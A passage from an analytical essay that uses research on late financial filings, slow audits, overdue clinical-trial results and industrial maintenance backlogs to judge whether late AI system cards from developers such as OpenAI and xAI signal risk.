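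Of the companies that promised to file within the grace period, 36 percent didn't. Investors seem to have guessed which ones, since those companies' shares fell about twice as far as the others' before anyone knew the outcome. Google made a similar promise in April 2025 when it said its report was "forthcoming," but it gave no date.

Some delays are uninformative. *Capital Market Consequences of Filing Late 10-Qs and 10-Ks* (Bartov, DeFond and Konchitchki, 2012), an earlier version of the study, gives the example of Bridgford Foods, which filed a day late because nobody had told its filing service to release the report. The researchers excluded 21 such cases.

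### Late filing and weak internal controls

Internal controls are the checks a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. They are the closest thing in this research to a safety culture because they concern how an organisation works, not just how well its business is doing.

*Did accelerated filing requirements and SOX Section 404 affect the timeliness* (Impink, Lubberink and colleagues, 2011) examined 38,414 annual reports for 1999 to 2006, of which 9 percent were late. From 2004, auditors also had to examine the internal controls of all but the smallest listed companies. Among these companies, 63 percent of late filers reported a material weakness, meaning a serious fault in those controls, compared with 7 percent of on-time filers and about 12 percent overall. Knowing that a report was late therefore raised the probability of a reported weakness from about 12 to 63 percent, while knowing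 that it was on time lowered it only to 7 percent. This difference is expected when a firm deadline makes lateness rare.

The link remained after Impink and colleagues allowed for company size, debt, losses, share returns, mergers and changes of auditor. Among companies that had filed on time the year before, their estimates imply that a material weakness multiplied the odds of filing late by 16 to 26, depending on the year. But lateness revealed a problem the company already had rather than predicting a new one. An auditor who finds faults needs more time, so weak controls probably caused many of the delays directly.

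This research also bears on whether cards are late simply because developers are busy. When the SEC shortened its deadlines, previously punctual companies were no more likely to become late, after Impink and colleagues accounted for companies caught up in a scandal over backdated stock options. The extra work of new audits raised late filing from 7 to 14 percent in 2004, their first year, but companies with sound controls did not contribute to the increase. AI developers may differ because their launch dates can change within days, while accounts departments know their deadlines years ahead.

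Share prices fell by 1.4 percent over two days when the notice gave no meaningful reason, compared with 0.7 percent when it gave only accounting or auditing reasons. If AI developers resemble these companies, xAI's failure to explain the missing Grok 4 card was itself a bad sign.

### Audits that take longer than expected

A restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has already published. In *The Relationship between Audit Report Lags and Future Restatements* (2014), Blankley, Hurtt and MacGregor asked whether slow audits go with later restatements. They measured audit lag as the number of days from the end of the financial year to the auditor's report. Because a complicated company takes longer to audit, they first estimated how long each audit should have taken, given the company's complexity, risk, deadlines, finances and internal controls:

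abnormal lag = actual lag − expected lag

Companies that later restated their accounts had longer abnormal lags. Audit Analytics' *Are Lengthy Audit Report Lags a Warning Signal?*, a data company's summary of the research, gives restatement rates for six groups of companies. Of the companies in the group with the shortest audits, which averaged 51 days, 6.7 percent restated. The rate fell slightly through the third group, at 63 days, then rose to 10.6 percent in the group with the longest audits, at 80 days. Up to a point, more time may mean more careful work.

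Blankley and colleagues found some support for time pressure as the cause, meaning that auditors who are running late rush to meet the filing deadline. They didn't test missed deadlines separately, so their result applies to slow audits, not late publication. The main confound is that a company with messy accounts may have both a slow audit and more errors, and a statistical model can't control for everything that makes accounts messy.

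The result is a reason not to rely on punctuality, since a rushed audit can still produce a report by the due date. It also suggests that, once exact dates are available for enough releases, a better measure for system cards would be the lag compared with what is normal for that kind of release.

### Overdue results of clinical trials

American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post results on a public registry within a year of taking the trial's main measurement on the last patient. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked all 4,209 trials they could identify as due by September 2019 in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (Lancet, 2020). Sponsors had reported 1,722 of them on time (40.9 percent) and another 964 late, for a total of 63.8 percent. The other 1,523 had no results on the registry. For the median trial, results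 came 59 days after the deadline.

DeVito and colleagues did not examine whether the trials reported late were worse run or whether patients came to harm. Their study therefore can't show that lateness predicts anything, but it helps explain why organisations report late.

Sponsors' capacity partly explains whether they report trial results on time. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of reporting on time were about 12 times higher for the sponsors with the most registered trials than for those with the fewest. Large sponsors can employ people who know the rules. A comment on a University of Oxford news page about the study recommended that research institutions appoint a senior "transparency officer" to help investigators report on time. But capacity can't be the whole explanation, because trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest on-time rate of any group, 31.4 percent.

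Companies' odds of reporting trial results on time were about three times those of universities and other non-commercial sponsors. But once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely to leave it unreported. That looks more like a decision about particular trials than a shortage of staff, although the study couldn't establish motives. OpenAI's record in early 2025 was similar on a much smaller scale, with one system card published 23 days late and a second never published.

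Weak enforcement probably matters most. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but DeVito and colleagues concluded that regulators' failure to enforce it was the likely reason for poor compliance. The FDA, the agency responsible, was still asking for voluntary compliance on March 30, 2026, when it wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the agency had found no submitted results for 29.6 percent of the trials it analysed. That is lower than the 36 percent in the 2019 data, but the FDA didn't disclose the period it had examined, so the figures may not be comparable. The agency agreed to publish its warnings to sponsors but refused a petition to impose fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

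When most sponsors miss a deadline, missing it is weak evidence about any one of them. Results missing from a registry may also have been published elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials that ended between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had posted results on a registry for 46 percent of them but had published journal articles on 69 percent. Counting only registry results would class many published trials as unreported, much as counting only system cards overlooks the GPT-4.1 scores on OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub.

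### Overdue repairs and inspections

Oil refineries, chemical plants and nuclear power stations often track overdue maintenance as a warning sign, and some accidents show why. In March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery started up a unit although staff had reported a faulty level indicator. The unit overfilled, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, the owner got permission to postpone an inspection from the end of 2001 to February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, down to a thin inner lining.

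The link between backlogs and danger is well established in these two cases, but the general claim that plants with longer backlogs have more accidents rests largely on engineering reasoning and investigations like these. Investigators look for overdue work after an accident, but they don't examine refineries that had the same backlog and no explosion. A proper test would record backlogs at many plants before any accident and then count leaks or fires, allowing for the age and type of plant.

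In *Thinking About Process Safety Indicators* (2009), Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has written about the Texas City refinery explosion, found that two influential guides to these indicators used the terms "leading" and "lagging" inconsistently. He also warned that tying managers' pay to an indicator can lead them to improve the figure without improving safety. A manager rewarded for having few overdue inspections could reschedule them instead of carrying them out, much as a developer could meet a deadline by publishing a placeholder system card.

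A late system card is more like a late incident report than an overdue repair. An overdue repair is dangerous in itself because the faulty part stays in use. A late card doesn't make the model any more dangerous, but, like a late incident report, it keeps other people from learning of a risk in time to take precautions.

### When lateness is informative

Lateness told investors most in finance, where several conditions held at once. System cards meet some of them.

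| Condition | Company accounts | Clinical trials | System cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | Yes | Yes | In California since 2026, for the largest models |
| Standard document | Yes, and audited once a year | Yes, a table of results | No, only a legal minimum |
| Lateness is unusual | Yes, 9% of annual reports | No, 59% late or missing | Apparently, since August 2025 |
| Many organisations | Thousands of companies | Hundreds of sponsors | A handful of developers |
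| Independent outcome | Share prices, auditors' findings | Not examined by DeVito and colleagues | Some outside tests, few known incidents |

The small number of developers is the hardest problem to fix, and the lack of independently measured outcomes is nearly as serious. In finance, outside auditors examine a company's records and report what they find, whereas outside testers of AI models usually see only what the developer gives them.

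A late system card is in one respect more informative than a late annual report, because a developer can delay a launch until the card is ready, while a company can't postpone the end of its financial year.

Companies that file late must explain why, and the research suggests that the explanation is useful. SB 53 does not require developers to explain a late transparency report.
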